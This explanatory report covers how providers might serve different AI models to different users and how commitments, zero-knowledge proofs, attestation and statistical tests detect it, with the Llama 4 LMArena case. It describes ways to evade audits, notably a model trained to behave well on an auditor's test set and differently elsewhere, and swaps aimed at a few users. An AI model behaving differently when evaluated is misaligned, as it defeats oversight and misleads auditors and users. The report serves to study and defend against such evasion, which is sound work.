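# Committing to one AI model for every user

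## What a model commitment is and what it must do to keep one model for everyone

A model commitment is a short string that a company publishes to fix an AI model in advance while keeping the model secret. People outside the company can check later answers against it. They need it because most people who depend on a model never have a copy of it. They send a question or an application to a server, and only the company knows which model produced the answer.

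A lender might use model A to decide most loan applications and a stricter model B for the rest, and keep secret its rule for choosing between them. Each applicant sends one application and receives one decision. A declined applicant would like to know what A would have decided, but only the lender can run A.

An applicant can tell little from a decision about which model made it. Suppose that A declines 30% of applicants, B declines 50%, and the lender sends one applicant in ten to B. After a refusal, the chance that the applicant was sent to B rises from 10% to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.27), or about 16%. After an approval, it falls to about 7%. So even an applicant who knew these rates, which nobody outside the lender does, would have to conclude after a refusal that A had probably made the decision.

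*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) calls this practice model swapping. It violates what the paper calls model uniformity, which requires the same model to make every prediction for every customer. A lender that passes an audit with model A and then deploys model B is also swapping models. The lender here is the provider, the party that runs the model and answers queries, whether or not it also built the model.

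### Commitments and hashes

The lender must first fix the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that, together with the model's architecture, determine what it computes. A commitment scheme does this in two stages. The provider computes a string c from the weights W and a random number r, and publishes c. Later it can open the commitment by revealing W and r, and anyone can recompute c and compare it with the published string.

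Two properties make a commitment useful. It is *binding* if nobody can feasibly open the same c to two different values, so a lender that committed to A cannot later present B as the model behind c. It is *hiding* if c reveals nothing about W, so the lender can publish c without giving its model to competitors.

The simplest construction uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, commonly 256 bits. Kwon (2025), in *Verifiable Exponential Mechanism for Median Estimation*, a paper on private statistics, gives it in one line. Applied to a model it reads:

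c = H(W, r)

Binding follows from collision resistance, meaning nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. Hiding holds in the random oracle model, an idealization in which the hash function returns a fresh random string for every new input.

The random number r stops competitors from confirming a guess about which model the lender uses. If the lender published H(W) alone, a competitor who suspected the lender of using a freely available model could download that model, hash it and compare the hashes. With r in the input, the competitor would also have to guess r, which is infeasible because r is 256 random bits. A provider that doesn't need to hide its use of a public model can leave r out, which lets anyone recompute the string.

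If the lender computed c honestly from model A and later wants to open it to model B, it has to try values of r until H(B, r) equals c. Each try succeeds with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, so the lender should expect to need about 2²⁵⁶ tries, or roughly 10⁷⁷.

A lender that plans the fraud before it publishes has an easier job, because any match between a hash of A and a hash of B will do. It computes H(A, r) for 2¹²⁸ values of r and H(B, r′) for as many values of r′, which gives 2²⁵⁶ pairs and about one expected match. This still takes about 7 × 10³⁸ hashes, or about 22 billion years at 10²¹ hashes per second. Both figures assume that nobody knows a better attack on the hash function than trial and error.

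### Merkle trees

A single hash over a large file has a practical drawback: whoever wants to check one piece of the file must read all of it. A Merkle tree removes the drawback by hashing the file in blocks and then hashing the hashes. For a model in four blocks, W₁ to W₄, the provider computes:

- h₁ = H(W₁), h₂ = H(W₂), h₃ = H(W₃), h₄ = H(W₄)
- h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)
- root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

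The root commits the provider to the whole file. To check block W₃ against it, a checker needs only the block and two hashes, h₄ and h₁₂. The checker hashes W₃ to get h₃, combines that with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines h₁₂ with h₃₄ and compares the result with the published root. Altering even one bit of W₃ changes h₃, h₃₄ and the root, so to hide the change the provider would have to find a collision in the hash function.

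The saving grows with the size of the file. Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves AI models from secure hardware, gives the example of 140 gigabytes of weights split into blocks of 4 kilobytes, with a root of 32 bytes. That makes about 34 million blocks, so in a tree that joins hashes in pairs, as above, the path from any block to the root needs 26 hashes, or 832 bytes. The root is binding but does not hide the file from someone who can guess it, so a provider with a secret model can publish H(root, r) instead.

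### Zero-knowledge proofs

Opening a commitment reveals the model, which the lender wants to avoid. A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes such a proof in terms of a relation between a public statement and a private witness. For the lender, the statement consists of the application, the decision and the commitment c, and the witness consists of the weights and r. The relation holds if the weights and r hash to c and the model with those weights turns this application into this decision. A zero-knowledge proof of this relation is called a *proof of inference*.

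Such a proof system must be complete, so an honest prover always succeeds, and sound, so a prover without a valid witness fails except with negligible probability. It must also be zero-knowledge, so the verifier learns only that a valid witness exists.

In principle the method works for any computation a model performs, but it takes a lot of computing, mostly by the prover, because the prover has to rewrite every step as arithmetic that the proof system can handle. Kwon proved that a noisy median over as many as 7,000 entries was computed correctly. Generating a proof took minutes and checking it took less than a second. One answer from a large language model takes far more computation than that median.

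### Remote attestation

Remote attestation relies on a trusted chip instead of a mathematical proof. When a server starts, a secure processor hashes the software and data loaded at startup and signs the resulting measurements with the hardware's own key. The user's software checks the signature and compares the measurements with the expected ones. The method's main advantage over zero-knowledge proofs is that the model runs at or near its normal speed, but the user has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's resistance to tampering.

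Tinfoil explains that an attestation report describes the machine at launch, before the server loads the weights from disk. An ordinary attestation therefore identifies the program but not the model it loads. To identify the model too, the start-up measurements must include the expected hash of the weights and the code that enforces it.

### A caveat from December 2026

Both techniques rely on assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard, and some of those assumptions recently came into doubt. On 2 December 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. On the same day, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move faster to algorithms that resist quantum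 computers. Its guidance listed older methods for them to look for, including pairing-based cryptography and all elliptic curves except two large ones. Groth16, the compact proof system that Kwon uses, depends on pairings, which are operations on special elliptic curves.

The advisory does not describe any of the listed methods as broken, but Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the list that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He took the mention of pairings as another hint. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less confident in that inference. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified the larger curve and the RSA keys that the new advisory still allows, so Hurst would expect the advisory to allow them with or without a new attack.

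If Valsorda is right, a provider with enough computing power might one day forge a pairing-based proof that A made a decision that B actually made. A hash commitment would survive such an attack because it does not use elliptic curves. The NSA's list covers only key establishment, signatures and certificates, so the absence of hash functions from it is not evidence that they are safe.

### Why publishing a commitment is not enough

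Suppose now that the lender computes c from model A with a sound hash function and posts c on its website. The lender still has four ways to give some applicants a different model. Preventing each one is a requirement, and any system that promises one model for everyone can be judged against all four.

**A per-answer check.** Each answer has to come with evidence that ties it to the commitment. Otherwise the lender could simply leave c on the website and keep running B for some applicants. The commitment would still be binding, but it would protect no one, because nothing in a decision refers to c and nobody asks the lender to open it. Luck and colleagues describe how such evidence would work for an insurance company that uses a private model to decide claims. The company returns the outcome with a zero-knowledge proof that its private model computed this outcome from the client's input,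 and that this model is the one behind the commitment the auditor approved. An attested server can serve the same purpose if the applicant's software checks the attestation report and confirms that the answer came from that machine. In both cases, an applicant whose decision came from B would not receive valid evidence, and would know it.

**No split view.** Suppose the lender computes a second commitment, to model B, and shows it to the applicants it wants to treat differently. Applicants in the larger group check their proofs against A's commitment, the others check theirs against B's, and every check succeeds. This is a split view, and no applicant can discover it alone. To prevent it, everyone must read the same commitment from the same place. Kwon's protocol assumes a public bulletin board where nobody can alter or erase an entry and every reader who asks for a given entry gets an identical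 copy. Kwon suggests a public blockchain as one way to build it. A transparency log, which is a public list that can only grow, is another, since outsiders can compare their copies of it.

A shared board is still not quite enough, because the lender could openly post both commitments on it and direct different applicants to different entries. A public rule must also determine which entry applies to everyone.

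The commitment and the proof have to cover every step that determines the decision, including any cut-off applied to the model's score. Otherwise, the lender could commit to one set of weights and still treat applicants differently. For example, its model may produce a score, and separate code may approve the loan if the score is above 600. If the lender raises the cut-off to 680 for some applicants, the effect is the same as using two models, even though the weights are the same for everyone.

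A provider has many more such openings with a language model. It can put different hidden instructions in front of the user's text, change the settings that control randomness, or filter the output. Tinfoil mentions two changes that a customer would find hard to notice. The provider could serve a quantized version of the model, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, or shrink the context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once) when traffic is heavy. Tinfoil adds that misconfiguration can also degrade quality, so gaps in what the commitment covers matter even when the provider is honest.

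Some inputs, such as income, must differ between applicants, and this gives the lender a place to hide a second model. If each application includes a "risk flag" field that the lender fills in, a single committed model can contain both A and B and use the flag to choose between them. Coverage therefore has to extend to the input. Applicants need to know which data about them the computation used and where that data came from.

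**Declared changes.** Lenders retrain their models as the economy changes, so a commitment that ruled out every update would be useless in practice. But if a lender can replace the commitment whenever it likes, showing everyone the same commitment at any given moment does little to ensure that they all get the same model. The lender could post B's commitment for the ten minutes in which it processes a certain application, then go back to A's. Everyone who looked during those ten minutes would see the same commitment, and every proof would be valid.

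The lender should therefore announce each change and when it takes effect, preferably in advance, and the old entries must stay visible. The lender can still switch models, but if it does so twice within ten minutes, anyone can see this in the record, and the lender has to explain why. Users of commercial models have a milder version of this problem today. According to Tinfoil, people sometimes report that test results from the same provider vary over time, and without a record of changes they cannot tell whether the model changed or the results varied for another reason.

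### Four meanings of "the same model"

People who ask for the same model as everyone else may want the same file, the same function, the same distribution of outputs, or the same treatment. A commitment stops the provider from later passing off a different model as the committed one. By itself, it doesn't guarantee the user any of these four things, and it doesn't help an applicant who only receives decisions.

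The *same file* means identical bytes. This meaning is the closest to a hash commitment, but it is too strict in one way. Saving the weights in another format changes every hash but may not affect the model's behavior. In many neural networks, a provider could also swap two internal units along with their connections, which would change the file without changing what it computes. A user who can check each answer against the commitment gets the same file as everyone else, as long as everyone has the same commitment.

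Two machines compute the *same function* if they give equal outputs for equal inputs. Running the same file does not guarantee this, because computers round their results and the order of operations affects the rounding. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different chips, or different software on the same chip, may add long sums in different orders. This makes no difference for nearly all applicants, but someone whose score is exactly at the cut-off could get a loan from one machine and a refusal from another. To strictly guarantee the same function, a commitment would have to fix the arithmetic as well as the weights.

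For language models, which usually generate text partly at random, the natural meaning is the *same distribution of outputs*. Two users who send the same prompt to one model will often get different answers, which is acceptable as long as each possible answer y to a prompt x has the same probability for both of them. No single answer can establish that. A provider could also violate this requirement while using the committed model for every answer. For example, it could draw ten answers to a question about loans, send some customers the one that recommends the most expensive loan, and discard the rest. A proof of inference would still succeed because the committed model did produce that answer.

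Private statistics has the same problem, because an analyst who adds random noise to protect people's data can distort a result and blame the noise. In Kwon's protocol, the people who supply the data also supply the randomness, and the analyst must prove that the result follows from it. A language model provider would need a similar arrangement, in which it does not control the random numbers.

Most loan applicants probably care most about the *same treatment*, which is also the furthest from anything a hash can fix. Yadav and colleagues use a definition called local individual fairness, under which similar people should get the same decision. A model f is ε-fair at a person x* if f(x) = f(x*) for every x within distance ε of x*. Their distance measure ignores sensitive features such as race or gender, so two people who differ only in those features are at distance zero.

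One model for everyone can fail this test badly, because the lender can merge its two models into a model C that applies B's rule to women and A's rule to everybody else. If the lender then commits to C, proves every decision and shows all applicants the same commitment, it satisfies all four requirements but treats people exactly as if it had used the two models separately.

An audit of C could expose this, provided that the lender has not seen the test data beforehand. Luck and colleagues showed that an audit can fail without that condition. They built training data from the auditor's test set, so that an honestly trained model learned one behavior for the test cases and another for everything else. One such model scored above 99% accuracy in the audit and below 30% on fresh cases of the same kind. Their attack on fairness audits produces a model that looks fair on the test set but decides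 by the sensitive attribute elsewhere. In these attacks, every cryptographic step is valid, but the provider commits to its model only after seeing the test data. They propose testing on data that is independent of the model and its training data, which an auditor can arrange by drawing fresh cases after the provider has committed.

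## Llama 4 on LMArena, and what testing from outside can show

LMArena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors compare language models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses the votes to estimate a strength πᵢ for each model i, such that model i beats model j with probability πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ), and ranks the models by a rescaled version of these strengths. Companies quote the ranking when they launch a model, which gives them a reason to enter the version voters will like best. In April 2025, the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered was different from the one it released.

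### The two Mavericks

Meta released Maverick on 5 April 2025 with open weights, so anyone could download it. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), cited an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of the model. The Decoder (2025), a technology news site, reported that this score put it in second place. Meta described the LMArena version in fine print as "optimized for conversationality", according to a news report that the AI Incident Database reproduces. Several testers soon found that Maverick performed quite differently on LMArena than elsewhere.

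LMArena responded within days, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April. It published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons and said Meta should have made clearer that the entry was a version customized to please human voters. It also promised to test the released model and update its policies. In the published comparisons, the experimental version tended to write long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. LMArena's style control setting adjusts scores for features such as length and formatting. With that setting on, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth.

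By 12 April, LMArena had ranked the released model 32nd. Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model* noted that this was behind older competitors such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. The 30-place drop probably exaggerates the difference between the two versions because, as The Decoder pointed out, the scores of neighboring models often differ only slightly.

Meta had partly disclosed the difference. The entry was named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that this label was correct and LMArena did not specifically forbid customized versions. The same article criticized the lack of any notice to readers that the freely available model had not earned the score. A Meta spokesperson said that the company experiments "with all types of custom variants". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had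 trained on test questions. He attributed the uneven quality people were seeing to hosting services that still had to stabilize their setups. That may explain why Maverick did better on some services than on others, but it can't explain the gap on LMArena, where Meta had said it was using a different version.

The rules were also stricter than Meta suggested in its defense. The policy that LMSYS (2024) published in March limited the arena's public leaderboard to models that third parties could access. Companies could test unreleased models anonymously, but those scores were supposed to stay private. The unreleased version of Maverick therefore seems to have been ineligible for the public leaderboard, but LMArena listed it anyway.

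Yann LeCun, who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's summary of the interview, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

LMArena has since tightened its rules. A 2025 revision of its *Chatbot Arena Policy* required services built on other companies' models to stay unchanged while listed, but did not require this of companies serving their own models. Under Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, a company can list a model up to two weeks before its public release if it confirms in writing that the listed and public versions are identical. If Arena finds that they differ, it removes the entry until it can test the public version.

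The policy does not describe how Arena would find out. If the model is open, a commitment made before the vote would let anyone check the file the company later released. But Arena only receives answers from the company's servers, so it would also need either a way to check each answer or to run the model itself.

### Many versions, one leaderboard entry

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines how common unreleased versions were on LMArena. Using data from 2 million comparisons, the researchers found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the run-up to Llama 4. To identify the companies behind anonymous entries, they asked the models who had made them and kept only consistent answers. They acknowledge that this method can misattribute some models. They also found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard matched the one available to the public through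 the company's API, the interface other programs use to query a model. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on LMArena.

A company that tests 27 variants and then serves the winner to everyone is not swapping models. The testing can still inflate the winner's score, because the highest of several noisy scores is on average higher than a typical one. To measure this, Singh and colleagues secretly entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

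LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the two scores had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap was noise. LMArena estimated that choosing the best of 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappears as new votes come in. It also denied giving large companies special treatment and said that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed.

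The two sides disagree about how much companies gain from private testing, but both accept that two copies of the same model can get different scores by chance. Different models can just as easily get the same score, so anyone who wants to know whether two services run the same model has to look at their answers rather than their scores.

### How a two-sample test works

Suppose a tester has a copy of the promised model and wants to know whether a company's API serves that model. The tester sends the same prompts to both, many times and with the same settings, and measures how far apart the two sets of answers are. A common distance measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Its square is

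D = (average similarity within set 1) + (average similarity within set 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

If the sets are alike, answers from different sets are about as similar as answers from the same set, and D is close to zero.

Suppose the tester asks each service five times to name a color, and the reference copy always replies "blue" while the API always replies "green". Let the similarity of two answers be 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Then D = 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, the largest possible value.

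The tester still has to work out how likely chance is to produce such a distance. If one model gave all ten answers, the labels "reference" and "API" are arbitrary. There are 252 ways to divide ten answers into two labeled groups of five, and only two separate the colors completely. The p-value, which is the probability of a distance at least this large if both services run the same model, is therefore 2/252, or about 0.8%. Testers commonly reject the claim that the models are the same when the p-value is below 5%. Larger samples have too many divisions to list, so the tester's computer shuffles the labels at random, perhaps a thousand times, and counts how often the shuffled distance is at least as large as the real one.

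A high p-value does not establish that the models are the same, because the tester may have sent too few prompts or the wrong ones. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, found that the models one reseller sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed measurably from the official ones. But it warns against treating a pass as proof that the models are the same, because the test covers only the samples evaluated.

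*Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Gao and colleagues, used this kind of test to check which model an API serves. Long answers rarely match word for word, so the researchers measured similarity by comparing two answers position by position. They applied the test to 31 commercial APIs for Meta's Llama models and flagged 11 as different from the reference. They also published a million answers from five models, including quantized and watermarked versions, so that others could develop better tests.

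A dishonest provider might recognize the method's prompts, because the test repeatedly asks the model to continue passages from Wikipedia. The provider could then send those queries to the genuine model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test designed to look like ordinary traffic. It sends each prompt to the API only once, and the prompts can be normal user questions.

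For each prompt, the tester also generates many answers with a local copy of the model. A scoring rule measures how unexpected each answer's words are to that local model, and the tester notes where the API's answer falls among the local ones. If it scores higher than 97 out of 100 local answers, its rank is r = 0.97. When the API serves the promised model, the ranks from many prompts should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch together, something has changed. With the n ranks in ascending order, the test measures the unevenness as

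ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

which compares each rank with the place it would have in a perfectly even spread. On the same number of API calls, Zhu and colleagues detected substitutions more reliably than with MMD. The substitutes included quantized models, models with further training, models with a hidden prompt that disabled their safeguards, and entirely different models.

### When an honest change looks like a swap

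Both tests rely on an honest provider running the model exactly as the tester does. But providers often add a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text), choose their own randomness settings, or store the weights less precisely. Each of these changes the distribution of answers, so a test for differences in distribution will detect it.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, tried to find behavior that a system prompt affects less than it affects wording. Many models can call tools, such as a calendar or an email program. AgentProv offers the model several tools that do the same job, for example Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and records which one it picks. Models have stable preferences among such tools, apparently from training. The test uses 20 situations with 50 queries in each and shuffles the order of the tools to prevent a bias toward the first one. It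 then compares how often the two services chose each tool and calculates a p-value by shuffling labels, as in the example with colors.

The researchers compared each of 36 open models with itself and with the others. AgentProv and Model Equality Testing both distinguished all 630 pairs of different models and gave no false alarms. The rank-based test also distinguished every pair, but gave two false alarms. When the researchers added system prompts to five models without changing the weights, AgentProv gave a false alarm in 7% of cases, the rank-based test in 53% and Model Equality Testing in 67%.

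Those comparisons assume that the provider replaces the model for every query. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for a provider that replaces it only some of the time. It starts from the observation that a change of settings tends to shift all the answers a little, while an occasional substitute leaves a few answers that look very odd. The tester runs each answer through a local copy of the promised model and calculates

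z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

The sums run over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer. For each token, s measures how improbable it was under the local model, and H and σ² are the mean and variance of s under the model's predictions at that point. The tester then looks for the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, at which the batch's z-scores add up to about zero. This removes most of the shift caused by an honest provider's settings. The test counts the answers that still have z above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would explain. To set that limit, the tester simulates 16 to 19 honest configurations and uses the most lenient threshold among them.

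With 200 queries per audit, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. This figure leaves out some of the most troublesome honest changes, because the researchers separately analyzed ten other services that used very low-precision weights, added their own system prompts or ignored the requested temperature. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges.

The chance of detection depended heavily on what the service used in place of the promised model. The table gives the probability of an alarm when a service promised Qwen3.8-27B but answered some of 200 ordinary user requests with a substitute.

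| What the service used instead | 5% of answers | 10% of answers | 25% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows concern the same older model. The test missed it almost entirely when it came from the developer's own platform, and doubling the number of queries did not help at the 10% substitution rate. How a provider runs a substitute can evidently matter as much as which substitute it is. The older tests, Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test, did even worse. After the researchers adapted them to tolerate the same honest settings, neither detected a 10% substitution in the two cases they tried.

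In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the problem for coding agents, which use a language model to read, write and run code. They took an honest service running Qwen3.5-27B and varied its configuration in nine legitimate ways, such as switching off step-by-step reasoning. Each of the six existing tests they tried, including the rank-based test and AgentProv, gave false alarms in at least one configuration. Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test gave a false alarm every time reasoning was switched off.

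A more tolerant threshold did not solve the problem, because some honest changes altered the agent's behavior more than real substitutions did. On the paper's scale, three of the honest configurations lay between 4.6 and 13.5 units from the default, while three altered versions of the model lay between 1.7 and 3.1. Any threshold loose enough to accept those honest configurations will also accept the altered models. Quadrupling the number of coding tasks raised the average false alarm rate from 23.7% to 37.0%, since with enough data a test will detect any difference, including a harmless one.

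CertClaim deals with this by listing in advance the configurations a provider may use. The auditor records honest behavior under each one, then compares the service with all of them using several kinds of evidence. The service passes only if a single configuration can explain all the evidence, so it can't pass by matching one configuration in its tool use and another in its wording. With the same evidence, the false alarm rate for Qwen3.5-27B fell from 68.6% to 1.4% when Lu and colleagues tested against the whole list instead of the default configuration alone. They also measured how well each method ranks dishonest services as more suspicious than honest ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. CertClaim averaged above 0.99 over eight models, while every existing method averaged below 0.77.

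The list makes the test fairer to providers, but users learn less from a pass. If the list includes the model with and without reasoning, a provider could give reasoning to one customer, withhold it from another and pass both audits. There may be lawful reasons to do so, but the two customers would get different distributions of outputs. CertClaim tests whether a provider uses the promised model in some permitted way, a weaker condition than treating all users alike.

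### Two users compare their answers

The tests so far need a trusted reference. For an open model, the tester can run the published weights, and for a closed model from a reseller, the tester can use the developer's own API. Wang and colleagues tried AgentProv on nine closed OpenAI models through the official API. It matched two samples from the same model in all nine cases and distinguished all 36 pairs of different models, so the method works without access to the weights. But users who suspect the developer itself of serving different models to different people have no independent reference, because the developer's API is what they want to test.

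Users can still compare their answers. Suppose two users each ask the same chatbot 100 times, in a new conversation each time, to name a color. The first user gets "blue" 62 times and the second gets it 45 times, for a total of 107 out of 200. If the same model answered both, dividing the 200 answers at random would give each user about 53 or 54 blues, and a split at least as uneven as 62 to 45 would happen about 2.4% of the time. By the usual 5% rule, the users would conclude that they had been talking to different systems.

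They cannot tell from the result which of them got the usual model. If the provider had given both of them model B, their answers would have matched, and they would have detected nothing.

It also doesn't show them why their answers differ. The chatbot may have remembered that the second user likes green, or the provider may have put the user's country into the system prompt. One user may have reached a server that stores the weights at lower precision, or the provider may have updated the model between the two experiments. To rule out these explanations, both users could open new accounts, turn off memory and send their queries at the same time through an API that lets them choose the settings. But they would then be testing the API with new accounts, and the provider could still treat their usual accounts differently.

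Larger groups can narrow down who got the unusual model. If a thousand users each compare their answers with everyone else's, one user with a different model may stand out. But at the 5% significance level, about 50 of them would get a false alarm even if the provider treated everyone the same. A simple correction is to require a p-value below 0.005%, which takes more queries or a larger difference between the models.

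Loan applicants can't run the experiment. Lenders are unlikely to let anyone submit the same application a hundred times, and if an applicant compares decisions with a neighbor, those decisions are about two different people.

### A swap aimed at a few people

Outside tests work best when a provider swaps models often and for everyone. Zhu and colleagues describe a service that sometimes uses a substitute with the formula

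P(y | x) = (1 − q(x)) · P_A(y | x) + q(x) · P_B(y | x)

Here P_A and P_B are the probabilities that the promised model and the substitute give answer y to prompt x, and q(x) is the probability that the provider uses the substitute. The provider can let q depend on the prompt and on earlier interactions. It could also let q depend on the user, setting it to 1 for a few chosen people and 0 for everyone else. An auditor outside that group would then receive only answers from the promised model, however many queries it sent.

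Pooling answers from the public does little to reveal whether a provider gives a few users a different model. Suppose model A answers "blue" to a question 60% of the time and model B 30%. If the provider gives B to one user in a thousand, the overall rate of "blue" answers falls from 60% to 59.97%. Even a tester who knew A's rate exactly would need about 21 million answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the provider instead used B for one query in a thousand, chosen at random, an audit of 200 queries would have an 82% chance of containing no answers from B.

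A targeted user who compared 100 answers with a friend's 100 would almost certainly notice a difference this large. But the user would have to think of making the comparison, and the provider could dispute the result, because ordinary answers carry no signature and other people can't be sure that the user copied them faithfully.

Each answer would be easier to check if providers cooperated. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, propose a watermark for the short summaries of reasoning that some services show with their answers. Before deployment, an auditor assigns each model a secret set of words and trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words more often in its summaries. The auditor can later count the words in a summary to judge whether it came from the model the provider claims to be using.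 Zhang and colleagues say that the check covers only the summary unless something else, such as attestation, ties the answer to it. Without that tie, the provider could produce the summary with the promised model and the answer with another. An audit that makes the provider prove which model produced a random sample of the answers it sent would not have this gap, although it could still miss a swap that affects very few people.

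## The visa lottery and the idea of one rule for every case

Outside tests examine a system after it is built. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposed that organizations design their decision systems from the start to leave evidence that other people can check. The law review article deals largely with government decisions, such as who gets a tax audit, an airport search or a visa. The rule behind such a decision may be an ordinary computer program instead of a trained model, but the people affected have the same problem as the loan applicant.

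Kroll and colleagues call their goal procedural regularity. Each participant should know that the same procedure applied to everyone and that nobody designed it to disadvantage them specifically. The first requirement is close to model uniformity, and the second is needed because a single rule for everyone can still target one person. For example, a tax agency could give extra weight to returns from people with a particular postal code, gender and birth month, which would often be enough to single out one person without naming them. The principle comes from American due process law. In an 1894 case, the Supreme Court found that a plaintiff had received due process because the laws that decided her rights applied to everyone in her position and did not target her individually.

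The article turns this principle into four conditions that software can meet:

- The organization used the same rule for every decision.
- It fixed and recorded the rule before it knew whom the rule would affect.
- The rule and the inputs are enough to reproduce each decision.
- No interested party controlled any random inputs.

### Why publishing the code falls short

Kroll and colleagues argued that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that an automated decision process is fair. They were responding to legal scholars, who had asked for more transparency in automated decisions for twenty years. Publishing the code is the obvious way to provide it.

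Publishing the program is insufficient partly because the published program may not be the one that ran. This can happen without any intent to deceive. For example, many US jurisdictions must have voting software certified before an election, but in many cases they have run newer, uncertified versions under pressure to add features or fix bugs.

Even with the right program, an outsider may be unable to repeat a decision, because the result can depend on the time of day, the files on the machine, or random numbers that change with every run. Randomness also gives a dishonest official an excuse. If a decision depends on a coin that lands heads 99 times out of 100, nobody can show that a decision based on tails was improper, since tails does sometimes come up.

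The source code for a rule learned from data shows how the system was trained but not what rule it learned. Some systems also update after every query, so any published version is out of date as soon as it appears.

Publishing the code can also do harm. Tax cheats could learn which entries on a return trigger an audit, and a lender's competitors could copy its formula. A full check would also require publishing the inputs, which would expose applicants' private data. Kroll and colleagues consider disclosure often unnecessary in such cases because commitments and zero-knowledge proofs can show that an organization followed a rule without revealing the rule.

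Kroll and colleagues are also skeptical of testing software after it is built. Audits that compare outputs for different inputs have a good record in some fields. One classic study of car dealers found that women and minorities got worse prices than white men even when they bargained in the same way. But for software, Kroll and colleagues rank this kind of testing as the least powerful method, because a tester often can't tell why an output changed. They add that no analysis of a finished program can settle every question about its behavior. To be certain that a program has a property, its designers must build it to guarantee that property.

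### An airport search that travelers can check afterward

People were publicly discussing the idea five years before the 2017 article. Zuckerman (2012), in *tsa pre check fairness and opaque algorithms*, wrote about a program that gives some frequent flyers a faster route through US airport security. He asked how anyone could know that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) wasn't excluding travelers of Arab heritage. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who later co-wrote the article, first replied in *Accountable Algorithms*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). The post distinguished transparency, which means the public knows the rule, from accountability, which means the public can check whether officials followed it in a particular case.

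The next day, Felten worked through an example in Princeton CITP's *Accountable Algorithms* (2012). In it, the TSA wants to search a random 5% of travelers without letting travelers know in advance, or staff choose, who will be searched.

1. Before the checkpoint opens, the TSA picks a secret number R and publishes a commitment to it.
2. Officials then roll dice in public to get a second number, Q. The key for the day is K = R + Q.
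3. A traveler named N arrives. A public function S(K, N), which gives "yes" for a random-looking 5% of names, determines whether the TSA searches this traveler.
4. At the end of the day, the TSA opens its commitment. The traveler adds R to Q and recomputes S(K, N).

Travelers can't predict a search because they don't learn R until the evening. The TSA has to commit to R before anyone rolls the dice, so it can't choose whom to search. If a traveler's result differs from what happened at the checkpoint, anybody can repeat the calculation and confirm that the TSA cheated. The method doesn't prevent cheating, and it detects cheating only if some travelers check their results.

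Readers pointed out that a smuggler could walk through once to find out whether the day's key selected his name and, if it didn't, come back with the contraband. Felten answered that N should be a unique identifier that travelers can't change, and that the TSA could search everyone who came through a second time.

The TSA can reveal R in the evening because an expired key is useless to a smuggler. A lender can't publish its model at the end of each day, and a visa office can't publish its applicants' files. In his 2015 Princeton dissertation, Kroll developed a protocol for such cases that combines commitments with zero-knowledge proofs. The article applies it to the visa lottery.

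### The lottery and its problems

As the article describes it, the US State Department runs the Diversity Visa Lottery every year to give permanent resident visas to 50,000 people from countries that otherwise send few immigrants. The department groups the applicants by region and puts each group in random order. A formula based on recent immigration determines how many people to take from the top of each list. Officials then screen the people selected and give visas to those who are eligible.

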